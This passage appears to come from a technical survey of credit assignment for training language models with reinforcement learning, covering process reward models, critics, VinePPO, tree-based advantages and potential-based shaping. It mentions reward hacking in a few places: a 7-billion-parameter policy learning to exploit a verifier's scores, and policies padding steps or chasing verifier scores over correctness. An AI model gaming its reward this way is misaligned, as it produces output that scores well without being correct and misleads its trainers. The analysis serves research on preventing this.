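Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, start with two copies of a language model. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stays fixed, while training changes the other copy, $\pi_\theta$. The score of an answer $y$ depends on how much more or less likely training has made it:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

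where $\beta$ is a constant. In the cross-entropy version, the predicted chance that the answer is correct is $1/(1+e^{-r(y)})$, and training compares this prediction with the verdict on the final answer. Another version, based on an algorithm called DPO, trains on pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the answer's score is the sum of its token scores:

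$$r(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

A model trained only on whole answers produces a score for every token, and adding the scores within a step gives a step score.

The total can be right even if the token scores are meaningless. Suppose a wrong solution has 200 tokens and $\beta = 0.05$, the value that Yuan and colleagues use. A total of −2 gives the solution a predicted 12% chance of being correct. The model can reach that total by making every token about 18% less likely than the reference model does, or by making ten tokens 98% less likely and leaving the rest unchanged. The loss is the same in both cases, and its derivative is the same for every token score, so each update pushes all 200 scores down equally. Jia and colleagues point out that this is uniform credit. Token scores can come to differ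 only because the model also learns from other solutions, where similar text may get an upward push.

Yuan and colleagues prove a further property that seems to give the scores more meaning. The running total up to token $t$ satisfies

$$\sum_{i \le t} r_i = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y_{\le t})}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right].$$

To see why, note that $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the ratio $\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, which splits into a ratio for the prefix and a ratio for the continuation. When the reference model writes the continuation, the second ratio averages to

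$$\sum \pi_{\text{ref}} \times \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = \sum \pi_\theta = 1,$$

which leaves only the ratio for the prefix. The running total is therefore a kind of value, an average of the scores that completed answers would get, with extra weight on high scores. The score of a token is the change in this value, which makes it a kind of advantage.

But the identity holds for any two language models, including one trained on reversed labels. It averages the model's own scores, not actual correctness. The running total estimates real success well only if the model accurately scores every answer the reference model might write, and the training data contain only eight answers per problem. Yuan and colleagues also argue that their value should be more accurate than sampled labels because it lies between a mean, as in soft labels, and a maximum, as in hard labels. But both are calculated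 from the model's own scores, so the argument assumes those scores are already good.

The identity also limits how high the scores can be. The running total is zero before any text, so the average of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over all answers is 1. If the reference model solves a problem 40% of the time, its correct answers can have an average score of at most $0.05 \times \log(1/0.4) \approx 0.05$, which corresponds to a predicted 51% chance of being correct. The scores therefore can't be accurate probabilities of success, though they may still rank answers well.

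### How well the ratio works

Yuan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 33,000 mathematics problems and used the lowest step score to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions from each of three other models. Averaged over these nine combinations, the DPO version chose a correct answer 50.4% of the time and the cross-entropy version 48.4%. A verifier trained on sampled labels with the Math-Shepherd method reached 47.8% and took about 39 times as much computation to develop as the cross-entropy version. The untrained model's log-probabilities alone reached 45.8%, so part of this success doesn't come from the new training. Further training on sampled step labels did not improve the results, though the team warns that noise in those labels could be the reason.

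These tests measure whether the scores help choose an answer, not whether they identify the faulty step. Jia and colleagues later trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier with the cross-entropy version and tested it on PROCESSBENCH. Its average F1 was 32.5, better than the 27.8 they got with Math-Shepherd labels, but it rejected about 60% of the sound grade-school solutions.

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (PRIME; Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used these scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The policy gets a reward at every token, although the checker judges only final answers. The scoring model needs only these judgments as labels, so PRIME can keep training it on the policy's latest solutions.

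In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the ratio depends heavily on exact wording. They compared it with an ordinary reward model, which computes its score from the language model's internal representation of the finished answer. Both learned to prefer four answers that agree with a statement over four that disagree. On paraphrases of these answers, the ordinary model ranked every pair correctly, while the ratio was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so training had reversed the ranking of the paraphrases.

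This is partly because the token probabilities at each position must add up to 1. If training makes "agree" more likely, it makes alternatives such as "concur" less likely, so an answer that uses "concur" gets a lower score. An ordinary reward model tends to score the two answers alike because their internal representations are similar.

The effect was smaller in more realistic tests. After training on general chat data, the ratio ranked 60% of paraphrased or translated pairs correctly, compared with 67% for the ordinary model. The ratio outperformed the ordinary model on mathematics and code, which were far from the training data, by 72% to 62%. Razin and colleagues scored only complete answers, but dependence on wording could matter at least as much for single steps, because each step score comes from fewer tokens.

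They also reject the explanation that the ratio is weak because such a model has to learn to write correct answers to recognise them. In one experiment, the models judged whether a route through a graph visits every point once and returns to its start. The ratio was right 99% of the time, but the same model could not write any correct routes. Yuan and colleagues had seen a related pattern when training their best verifier reduced its own accuracy at solving competition problems from 45% to 26%.

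### Learning which prefix matters

Jia and colleagues replace the sum with a version of the minimum rule. Their method, LCA (learnable credit assignment), treats a solution as a bag and its prefixes as the instances in it. The verifier predicts $p_t$, the probability that the first $t$ steps contain an error, and training combines these predictions into one prediction for the solution. The solution's label is 1 if its final answer is wrong and 0 if it is right.

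The most direct way to combine the predictions is to take the highest. When Jia and colleagues tried this, the verifier ended up acting as an ORM. On 1,024 wrong solutions, its average prediction stayed near zero until the last step and then jumped. The last prefix is the whole solution, so a verifier can fit the labels perfectly by judging only that prefix and predicting zero for the others.

LCA uses a weighted average instead:

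$$\hat p = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j} e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

The streaming probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses similar weights, but it averages the losses from all positions, whereas LCA averages the predictions and computes one loss from that average. Here too, a lower temperature $\alpha$ brings the result closer to the maximum. The table shows the loss for the rectangle solution, whose mistake is in step 3, under three sets of predictions.

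| Predictions after steps 1 to 5 | Maximum | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 (collapsed) | 0 | 0.027 | 0.90 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 (accurate) | 0 | 0.004 | 0.22 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 (flags everything) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum can't distinguish the three. The weighted average raises the loss for the collapsed predictions, but the loss is lowest when the verifier flags every prefix, including the two correct ones. Only right solutions can correct this, because they contain similar openings labelled 0. A high temperature strengthens the pressure to flag every prefix in a wrong solution, while a very low one concentrates training on a single prefix, so the verifier learns little about the other faulty ones.

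Jia and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, only a verifier that labels every prefix correctly minimizes the loss. The theorem requires the minimum rule to hold exactly, so any solution that reaches the right answer after a faulty step violates this condition. It also requires a limit on how much more often any group of correct prefixes appears in wrong solutions than in right ones. This limit would be hard to meet for problems that the model almost never solves, because their correct openings appear mostly in wrong solutions.

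Finally, the proof needs a temperature below 0.5 in every case, and below about 0.24 for solutions of up to ten steps. The main experiments use a temperature of 1, so the proof does not cover them. The proof also describes the best possible verifier given unlimited data, which training may not find. In practice the team treats the weights as fixed when it computes each update, so that an early wrong guess doesn't reinforce itself. In one experiment this raised average F1 from 62.5 to 64.3.

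### Testing LCA

Jia and colleagues compared LCA with other ways of training a verifier without human step labels. These included the methods discussed above and PQM, which trains a verifier to rank steps using an estimate of where the first error is. The first two columns show average F1 on PROCESSBENCH for two sizes of verifier. The third shows the share of correct answers when the larger verifier chose among 8, 32 or 64 solutions to competition problems, averaged over the three models that wrote the solutions.

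| Method | F1, 7 billion parameters | F1, 3 billion | Right answers chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCA | 40.2 | 37.6 | 55.2% |
| PQM | 38.1 | 30.2 | 52.0% |
| Probability ratio (Yuan and colleagues) | 32.5 | 30.9 | 49.6% |
| OmegaPRM (Luo and colleagues) | 30.8 | 25.3 | 46.1% |
| Corrected sampled labels (Ding and colleagues) | 29.1 | 25.9 | 54.2% |
| Math-Shepherd labels | 27.8 | 21.8 | 53.8% |

LCA leads in every column without sampling any completions. With the larger verifier, however, its lead comes from the easier problems. PQM scored higher on the two olympiad-level sets, where LCA located the error in only 15% and 11% of the flawed solutions.

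LCA's training used no step labels, but the choice of temperature did. The team tried 20 values and kept the one with the best F1 on the MATH part of PROCESSBENCH, where experts had marked the errors. It also used that part to set the decision thresholds for PQM, OmegaPRM and the probability ratio, so those methods benefited from the labels too. A developer with no marked solutions would have to guess the temperature, and the best value ranged from 0.03 to 1 across experiments.

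The training data may matter more than the choice among these methods. Ding and colleagues reported an F1 of 59.1 for their verifier, which started from the same model. Jia and colleagues got 29.1 when they applied the same correction to the Math-Shepherd solutions. LCA was also trained on those solutions and might do better with others. Its score of 40.2 is well below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues obtained with human labels, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their method still trails verifiers trained on such labels.

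A second test removed the noise that final answers introduce. Jia and colleagues took 30,000 solutions from PRM800K, half of them flawed, labelled each solution as wrong if a human had marked an error anywhere in it, and discarded the positions of the marks. With these labels the minimum rule holds by construction. A 4-billion-parameter verifier trained with LCA at a temperature of 0.2 had an average F1 of 64.3, nearly as high as that of a verifier trained on the marks themselves. So one accurate verdict per solution was enough to recover most of the benefit of training on the marks. But the verdicts came from people who had checked the steps, which takes far more work than comparing final answers.

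To imitate the errors in cheaper labels, the team replaced a fifth of the sound solutions with flawed ones that were still labelled "correct". F1 fell only to 62.0. More than a fifth of olympiad solutions with right answers contain faulty steps, so labels from final answers could be much noisier than the labels in this test.

LCA also worked outside mathematics. On questions from 14 subjects, including law and health, its F1 was 46.0, against 49.5 with full step labels. Here too, step labels were used to derive the solution labels and to choose the temperature.

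### Doing without final answers

Gadetsky and colleagues train a step verifier without final answers as well. Their unsupervised PRM (May 2026) learns from the judgments implicit in a language model's probabilities. To test whether step $j$ is the first error, they write out the problem and the solution with a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after step $j$. The score of position $j$ is the sum of the log-probabilities the language model gives to these signs. For a solution with no error, every step gets a plus sign. The objective for training on human marks has the same form, but uses the verifier's probabilities instead of the language model's.

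Suppose the model's probabilities for the plus sign after the five steps of the rectangle solution are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4. The probability that step 3 is the first error is then 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.3), or about 0.50. Step 2 is the next most likely first error, at 0.18, and the probability of no error is about 0.03.

Judging solutions together can make such judgments more reliable, so Gadetsky and colleagues put about 13 marked solutions into one text. The model then judges each solution with the earlier ones and their marks as examples. A set of marks scores well if each mark is plausible given those before it. With about six steps per solution, there are close to 100 billion possible sets, too many to score, so a verifier built on the same language model proposes one position per solution. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring proposals more likely, and an extra term in the objective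 keeps the verifier from becoming certain too early. After training, the verifier judges each solution separately.

Joint scoring has a loophole. If every solution in the text has its first step marked wrong, or none has any error marked, the model gives the next identical mark a high probability. The team therefore subtracts a penalty when more than about three-quarters of the marks in a text fall into these two categories.

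The verifier was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on PRM800K solutions without the human labels. Its F1 on PROCESSBENCH averaged about 48, compared with 37 when the untrained model scored each solution separately. The largest gains were on the olympiad-level sets, from 29.4 to 42.7 and from 26.6 to 39.8. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of joint scoring and training, because the baseline had neither. The average is also higher than LCA's 40.2, but LCA used a different model with half as many parameters.

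When the verifier chose among eight solutions from a mathematics model, it picked a correct answer 60.1% of the time. A verifier trained on the human marks in the same set-up scored 60.0%, and eight other verifiers scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. A perfect verifier would have scored 69.1%. The test barely separates the verifiers, so it is weak evidence that human marks are unnecessary.

The reinforcement learning results are more informative. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with the verifier's scores as its only reward. It averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 43.2% for the same model trained on whether its final answers were right. However, a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model eventually learned to exploit the verifier's scores, so the verifier isn't reliable for every policy. The method also depends on the language model's own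 judgment, so joint scoring will probably miss any kind of mistake that the model consistently overlooks.

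## How do estimates of success assign credit to tokens in reinforcement learning?

Final answers can also provide a training signal for every token without a step verifier. The policy has some chance of success from each prefix, and a token gets credit if it raises that chance. The chance is hard to estimate because a trainer observes only whether finished answers are right.

### Credit as a change in value

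Let $V_0$ be the value of the bare question and $V_t$ the value after token $t$. If the only reward $R$ comes at the end, the token's advantage is

$$A_t = V_t - V_{t-1}, \qquad \text{with } V_T = R.$$

When we add up the advantages, the intermediate values cancel, which leaves

$$A_1 + A_2 + \cdots + A_T = R - V_0.$$

The same holds for whole steps. The five steps of the rectangle solution receive credits of +0.1, +0.1, −0.5, 0 and −0.1. These add up to −0.4, which equals the final reward of 0 minus the starting value of 0.4.

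Starting the sum at a later position gives

$$R - V_{t-1} = A_t + A_{t+1} + \cdots + A_T.$$

The later terms average to zero over the policy's own continuations, because an advantage compares a token with what the policy would write on average. So $R - V_{t-1}$ is an unbiased estimate of $A_t$, but it includes noise from every later token. For step 1 of the rectangle solution, the estimate is −0.4, which is +0.1 for the step itself plus −0.5 for the later steps. This noise could be removed if the true values were known.

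### The learned critic

PPO estimates the values with a critic, a second model that GRPO doesn't use. The critic outputs a number at every token, and training moves all these numbers towards the answer's final reward. The critic therefore learns to forecast that reward from the tokens so far, just as a classifier trained on a sequence's label copied to every token learns to forecast that label.

To turn the critic's predictions $\hat V_t$ into advantages, PPO uses a formula from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, who developed it to teach simulated robots to run and stand up. Let $\delta_t = \hat V_t - \hat V_{t-1}$ be the predicted change at token $t$, with $R$ in place of the last prediction. Then

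$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots + \lambda^{T-t}\,\delta_T,$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. (The full formula also discounts delayed rewards, but language-model trainers usually switch the discount off.) The table applies three choices of $\lambda$ to the rectangle solution, assuming that the critic's values are accurate.

| λ | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 (the mistake) | Step 4 | Step 5 |
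|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | +0.02 | −0.16 | −0.53 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| 1 | −0.40 | −0.50 | −0.60 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

With an accurate critic, all three are right on average, and $\lambda = 0$ has much less noise than $\lambda = 1$. The choice of $\lambda$ matters more when the critic is inaccurate. Suppose the critic misses the mistake and predicts 0.8 after step 3. At $\lambda = 0$ the step gets +0.2, so training makes the mistake more likely. At $\lambda = 1$ the step still gets −0.6, because the formula reduces to $R - \hat V_{t-1}$. The critic is then only a baseline that depends on the prefix, so its errors add noise but no bias. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the more serious problem because it remains even with unlimited samples.

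Intermediate values of $\lambda$ are awkward for long answers. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the weight of a later change halves about every 14 tokens, so the credit of a token a thousand positions before the end depends almost entirely on the critic. Language-model trainers often set $\lambda$ to 1. With that setting, if rewards and predictions lie between 0 and 1, no token can get positive credit in a wrong answer or negative credit in a right one, and the critic affects only the size of each token's credit.

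### How well critics judge partial answers

*VinePPO* (2024, published at ICML 2025) checked the critic of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model against near-exact values, obtained by sampling 256 completions from each reasoning step. The share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of these values rose to about 65% during training. But for most of training, when given five possible next steps sampled from the same prefix, the critic gave the best one the highest value about as often as a random choice would. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. The paper suggests that the critic had memorised common openings and generalised poorly to the more varied later steps.

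This did not show up in a standard diagnostic, explained variance, which is the share of the variation in rewards that the critics' predictions account for. It was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates good training. But a critic could score well by recognising which questions are easy. If it gave the same value to every prefix of every response to a question, it would account for the differences in reward between questions but assign no credit to any step.

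In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in more recent models. They sampled completions at several points in each answer and compared the measured changes in success with the critic's predictions. The critic got the direction of change right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. In one answer, the model went from correctly stating that sin² x = 0 to falsely claiming that x = 0 is the only solution. The chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic predicted a rise of 0.036. Such errors matter even at $\lambda = 1$, because the difference in credit between neighbouring tokens equals the predicted change.

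Their remedy starts from the log-odds of success, $\log\frac{V}{1-V}$. By Bayes' rule, a token changes the log-odds by

$$\log \frac{P(a_t \mid \text{prefix},\, R=1)}{P(a_t \mid \text{prefix},\, R=0)},$$

which compares how often the token occurs in successful and in failed continuations. When step 3 of the rectangle solution lowers the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.1, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.11, so the step must be 13.5 times as common in failed continuations as in successful ones. Their method, TPPO, has the critic output one increment per token, adds the increments up and converts the running total into a probability. Any sequence of values strictly between 0 and 1 has such increments, so the critic can express nothing new. But each increment now gets feedback from every later position, which may make changes easier to learn.

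On mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks, TPPO's average score was higher than PPO's by 7.0 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter model. The critic itself improved much less. With the policy held fixed, the share of changes in its value estimates that went in the right direction rose from 50.7% to 52.7%, and from 51.1% to 53.9% among changes that stood out from the sampling noise. A critic this close to chance can't reliably locate good and bad steps, so the better scores may come largely from values that are more accurate overall.

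### Sampling completions instead

VinePPO drops the critic. After each reasoning step it estimates the value as Math-Shepherd's soft labels do, from $K$ completions, which the current policy writes. If $s_t$ is the prefix before step $a_t$ and $s_{t+1}$ the prefix after it, the step's advantage is

$$\hat A(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \gamma\,\hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t), \qquad \hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k,$$

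where $r$ is zero except at the end, $\gamma$ is the discount, usually 1, and $R_k$ is the reward of completion $k$. All tokens in a step share its advantage. The extra completions only supply the estimates, and the policy trains on the original solutions. Zhang gives a different formula for this method, the final reward minus the value of the prefix. That version has the same average effect but would assign negative credit to steps 1 and 2 of the rectangle solution, while the formula in the paper can reward them.

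With $K = 9$, the paper's default, a single estimate is rough. The measured effect of step 1 in the rectangle solution would be +0.1 with a standard error of 0.23, so it would often have the wrong sign. The effect of the mistake in step 3 would be easier to detect, at −0.5 with a standard error of 0.19. An error in one estimate also shifts credit between neighbouring steps. If the value after step 2 is estimated 0.2 too high, step 2 gets 0.2 too much credit and step 3 gets 0.2 too little, while the total stays correct. Unlike a critic's errors, these errors are independent from one solution to the next, so they average out.

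Between 70% and 90% of the sampled values were within 0.05 of the near-exact ones. An estimate from nine completions cannot come that close to a true value of 0.5, because the nearest possible estimates, 4/9 and 5/9, are 0.056 away. Most prefixes must therefore have had values near 0 or 1, where the policy nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds and little credit is left to divide among further steps.

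The table gives the percentage of test problems solved after training. All methods trained on 64 solutions per question, not counting VinePPO's extra completions.

| Model and problems | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion parameters, grade school | 44.6 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| 1.1 billion, competition | 17.8 | 18.1 | 23.0 |
| 7 billion, grade school | 74.8 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| 7 billion, competition | 36.4 | 42.8 | 46.0 |

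PPO beat GRPO in all four settings even though its critic could hardly rank the next steps, so a critic can be useful as a baseline without identifying which step was good. The two PPO-based methods differ only in how they estimate values, so comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of that change. Even one completion per step worked better than the critic. For the smaller model on competition problems, accuracy was 18.1% with the critic, 19.9% with one completion, 21.2% with three and 23.0% with nine.

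Each VinePPO training step took up to five times as long as a PPO step for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger one. But VinePPO needed so many fewer steps that it reached PPO's best accuracy on competition problems in a third of the time with the smaller model and two-thirds of the time with the larger one. It also saves the memory PPO uses for its critic, about 112 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters.

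Those solutions were short. Completions that start at evenly spaced steps are on average half as long as the full solution, so nine completions at each of $n$ steps contain about $4.5n$ times as many tokens as the solution. That is 45 times as many for ten steps and 450 times as many for a hundred.

Zhang cautions that feeding a prefix back into a model may not restore the exact internal state the model had when it first wrote the text, so restarts that should be identical can behave differently. Zhang recommends repeating some restarts to measure this noise.

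### Reusing answers in a tree

As the step reward hidden in GRPO shows, a group of answers to one question already contains some value estimates. Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, arrange the group as a tree in which answers share a path for as long as their tokens agree. Their procedure, Prefix-to-Tree, sets the value $V(s)$ of each prefix to the average reward of the answers that begin with it. A training method built on it, TEMPO, adds the change in this value to GRPO's advantage:

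$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

The value changes only at forks, where answers that were identical so far continue with different tokens. Everywhere else the advantage is the same as in GRPO.

In the earlier group of eight answers, four share an opening, including the only two correct ones. If these four later split into a correct pair and a wrong pair, the value rises from 0.25 to 0.5 at the opening, then goes to 1 for the correct pair and 0 for the wrong pair at the split.

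| Answers | Tokens away from these forks | Token that starts the opening | Token at the later split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct | +1.73 | +2.31 | +2.89 |
| Two wrong, same opening | −0.58 | 0 | −1.73 |
| Four wrong, other openings | −0.58 | −1.15 | not reached |

Wrong answers with the good opening are no longer penalized for it, and the choice that separated them from the correct ones gets three times the usual penalty. This adds a comparison between a prefix and the one just before it, which the step reward implicit in GRPO lacks.

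The corrections also satisfy the telescoping identity, so along any answer they add up to $(r_i - \text{mean}(r))/\text{std}(r)$, exactly the credit that GRPO gives to a single token. In a 500-token answer, the corrections therefore make up only about 0.2% of the summed credit, although they fall on tokens where the policy had a real choice and the gradient tends to be larger. Each value is also estimated from few answers. After the last fork, the value is the answer's own reward, so if one answer begins with "Let" and another with "Suppose" and only one happens to succeed, the difference in reward is credited to those words.

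Tran and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on six answers per question. On competition problems, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 87.0% accuracy with TEMPO, compared with 82.4% with GRPO, and the 4-billion-parameter model reached 91.0%, compared with 87.6%. On medical examination questions, TEMPO improved each model's accuracy by about three points. With TEMPO, the larger model reached GRPO's best accuracy 1.4 times as fast in mathematics and 1.6 times as fast in medicine.

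Other results in the same paper suggest a smaller effect. When the team varied the group size between three and nine for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on the same problems, TEMPO led GRPO by only 0.5 to 2 points. The team also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, and a shared path would probably make up a smaller fraction of longer answers. The model learned faster on questions whose groups had more forks at the start of training, but those questions may have been easier for other reasons.

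The older methods also rank differently here than in *VinePPO*. GRPO was slightly ahead of PPO on competition problems and three to four points ahead on medical questions. How well a team tunes PPO may matter as much as the difference between the algorithms.

Other methods build the tree on purpose. If a policy generates four versions of the first third of an answer, four continuations of each for the second third, and four more of each for the last, it produces 64 complete answers. Each value estimate after the first third uses 16 of these answers, and each estimate after the second third uses four. The policy generates 84 segments, compared with 192 for 64 separate answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes TreePO as a similar method that compares each answer with the average of its subgroup at every depth. TreeRL branches at tokens where the policy is uncertain.

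*TreeHCA* (2026) describes similar trees for agents, where branches that share a history also avoid repeating earlier interaction. One method chooses the turns to branch from at random, while another favours turns where the policy was uncertain and penalises returning to the same turn too often.

### Values for longer segments

Many tokens need no estimate of their own. Suppose the policy gives a token probability $p$. The value before the token is then a weighted average of the value after it, $V_{\text{after}}$, and the average value after the alternatives, $V_{\text{other}}$, so

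$$A = V_{\text{after}} - \left[p\,V_{\text{after}} + (1-p)\,V_{\text{other}}\right] = (1-p)\,(V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{other}}).$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, a token that the policy writes 99% of the time must have an advantage between −0.01 and 0.01. A trainer loses little by estimating values only at the start and end of a longer segment and giving all its tokens the same advantage, equal to the sum of their separate advantages.

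*Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) uses this intermediate scale. One version samples completions at the segment boundaries, as VinePPO does but at fewer points. This still takes too much compute for long reasoning, so another version cuts the text at fixed token intervals and arranges the segments in a tree. Fixed cuts make the tree simple to build, but a boundary can fall in the middle of a calculation, and a segment that contains both a good idea and a mistake gets one number for both.

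The policy's uncertainty shows where credit could be large, but not whether the token it chose was good. Tran and colleagues also tested a version of GRPO that updates only the 20% of tokens where the policy was most uncertain. On competition problems, this version scored slightly lower than ordinary GRPO with the smaller model (81.7% against 82.4%) and slightly higher with the larger one (88.2% against 87.6%).

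### What potential-based shaping guarantees

A trainer may want to add step rewards from another source, such as a verifier's scores, without changing which answers are best, but a careless addition can change them. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, describes an experiment in which a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The program earned a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles. A policy that earns a verifier's score for every step could similarly increase its total reward by writing more steps.

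Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential shaping is safe. With a discount $\gamma$ and any function $\Phi$ of the situation as the potential, it adds

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

whenever the program moves from $s$ to $s'$. Every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is then optimal without it, and the reverse. They also proved that no other form of extra reward has this guarantee unless one knows more about the task. Under this rule the bicycle would lose on the way back whatever it gained on the way out.

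The proof works because the extra terms lower the expected total after every action in situation $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. Klassen notes that this holds for any policy, not just the best one, so nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal.

In text generation, $s$ is a prefix, and a reward equal to a verifier's score after a step minus its score before the step has the required form. Without a discount, the theorem also requires the potential to be zero once the answer is complete. If the total reward includes the verifier's score of the finished answer, the policy learns to maximise the correctness reward plus that score, which may favour answers that score well without being correct. The trainer can prevent this by setting the final potential to zero, so that the last step subtracts the score reached by the earlier steps.

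If the trainer credits each token with all the rewards that follow it, the shaped rewards add up to $R - \Phi(s)$, so the potential acts as a baseline. It can reduce the noise, especially when it is close to the true value, but it gives the policy no new information about what is good. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved a related result for programs that store an estimated value for each action. Such a program makes the same updates with shaping as it would without shaping from different initial estimates.

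A trainer who instead credits each step only with its own shaped reward loses this protection. Schulman and colleagues show that generalized advantage estimation is a form of shaping, with the critic as the potential and $\lambda$ as an extra discount on later rewards. Any potential is safe at $\lambda = 1$, but at $\lambda = 0$ a potential that rises after a mistake rewards the mistake. This happens with the critic that predicted 0.8 after step 3, even though the rewards have the form that the theorem requires.

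## Can credit be read from the reward model or the policy instead?

Training a critic or sampling extra completions adds computation to every update. A trainer can avoid much of this computation by using numbers that the models already produce. A reward model builds an internal representation of every token before it outputs a score, and the policy computes a probability distribution at every position. Several methods use these numbers to divide a known reward among the tokens. However, neither model learned to identify which token was responsible for the result.

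### Predicting the outcome at every step

*RUDDER*, the origin of these methods, trained a separate model to divide the scores of video games. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, learns to predict a game's final score at every step. If $g_t$ is its prediction after step $t$, that step gets the reward

$$r_t = g_t - g_{t-1}.$$

An extra reward at the end makes up any difference between the last prediction and the actual score. In the ideal division, the expected sum of later rewards is always zero. The paper proves that each step's expected reward then equals the change in expected return from one action to the next. In text generation, this change is the token's advantage.

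The rewards are only as accurate as the predictions. If the prediction moves from 0.50 to 0.55 and then to 0.49 when nothing important has changed, two steps get spurious rewards of +0.05 and −0.06. A recurrent network reduces this problem because its memory tends to keep the prediction steady until something relevant happens.

Later steps can also hide the importance of earlier ones, which the paper calls "explaining away". If a player picks up a key and every later screen shows the key, a network can predict the score from the last screen alone and give the pickup no credit. The paper's network therefore takes as input both the current screen and its change from the previous one. A written solution has the same problem, because its last line contains the answer.

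On 52 Atari games, RUDDER learned faster than ordinary PPO in 32 and slower in 20. Its final scores were higher in 29 games and lower in 23, a difference that could be due to chance. The improvement was clearer in four games chosen for their long delays between action and reward.

Some later methods drop the prediction model. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one, IRCR, that uses uniform credit.

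### Attention weights

Most reward models are transformers, which update each token's representation with a weighted average of information from other positions. These attention weights are positive and add up to 1. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take the weights that the reward model's last layer uses when it computes the score. If token $t$ has weight $\alpha_t$ and the response's reward is $R$, the token gets

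$$r_t = \alpha_t R.$$

With a reward of 2, a token with 30% of the attention gets 0.6.

A high weight suggests that the score uses information at that position. But by the last layer, that position's representation includes information from earlier tokens, so a high weight on a full stop may reflect the whole sentence before it. The weights also can't distinguish good tokens from bad ones because, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, every share has the same sign as the total. An insult in an otherwise helpful response therefore gets a positive reward if it receives attention.

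The paper argues that its method is a form of potential shaping and therefore preserves the best policies. But the shaping theorem requires a potential that depends only on the prefix, and the paper's potential, $R$ times the sum of the attention weights so far, also depends on how the response ends. The best policies still stay the same when the shares replace the original reward, because the shares add up to it.

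The updates can still be wrong. PPO credits a token only with rewards from its position onwards, assuming that a token can't affect earlier rewards. Here it can, because every token's share depends on the final score. Suppose the last word decides whether the reward is 0 or 1 and has 10% of the attention. Choosing the right word raises the total reward by 1, but PPO credits the word with only 0.1, because the other 0.9 goes to earlier tokens.

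The method helped in tests by Chan and colleagues, but partly for reasons unrelated to attention. In a dialogue task, the average reward during training was 5.78 with a single reward at the end, 6.55 with attention-based shares and 6.44 with equal shares, so most of the gain came from spreading the reward out. Attention mattered more when the model wrote positive film reviews, where the average was 7.21 with a single reward, 8.32 with attention-based shares and 6.60 with equal shares.

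### Scores on successive prefixes

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, apply the reward model's output layer at every token instead of only the last. If $R(x, y_{\le t})$ is the score after $t$ tokens of a response to prompt $x$, token $t$ gets

$$r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1}).$$

Tokens can now get positive or negative credit. Because each score depends only on the prefix, this is valid potential-based shaping and doesn't change which policies are best.

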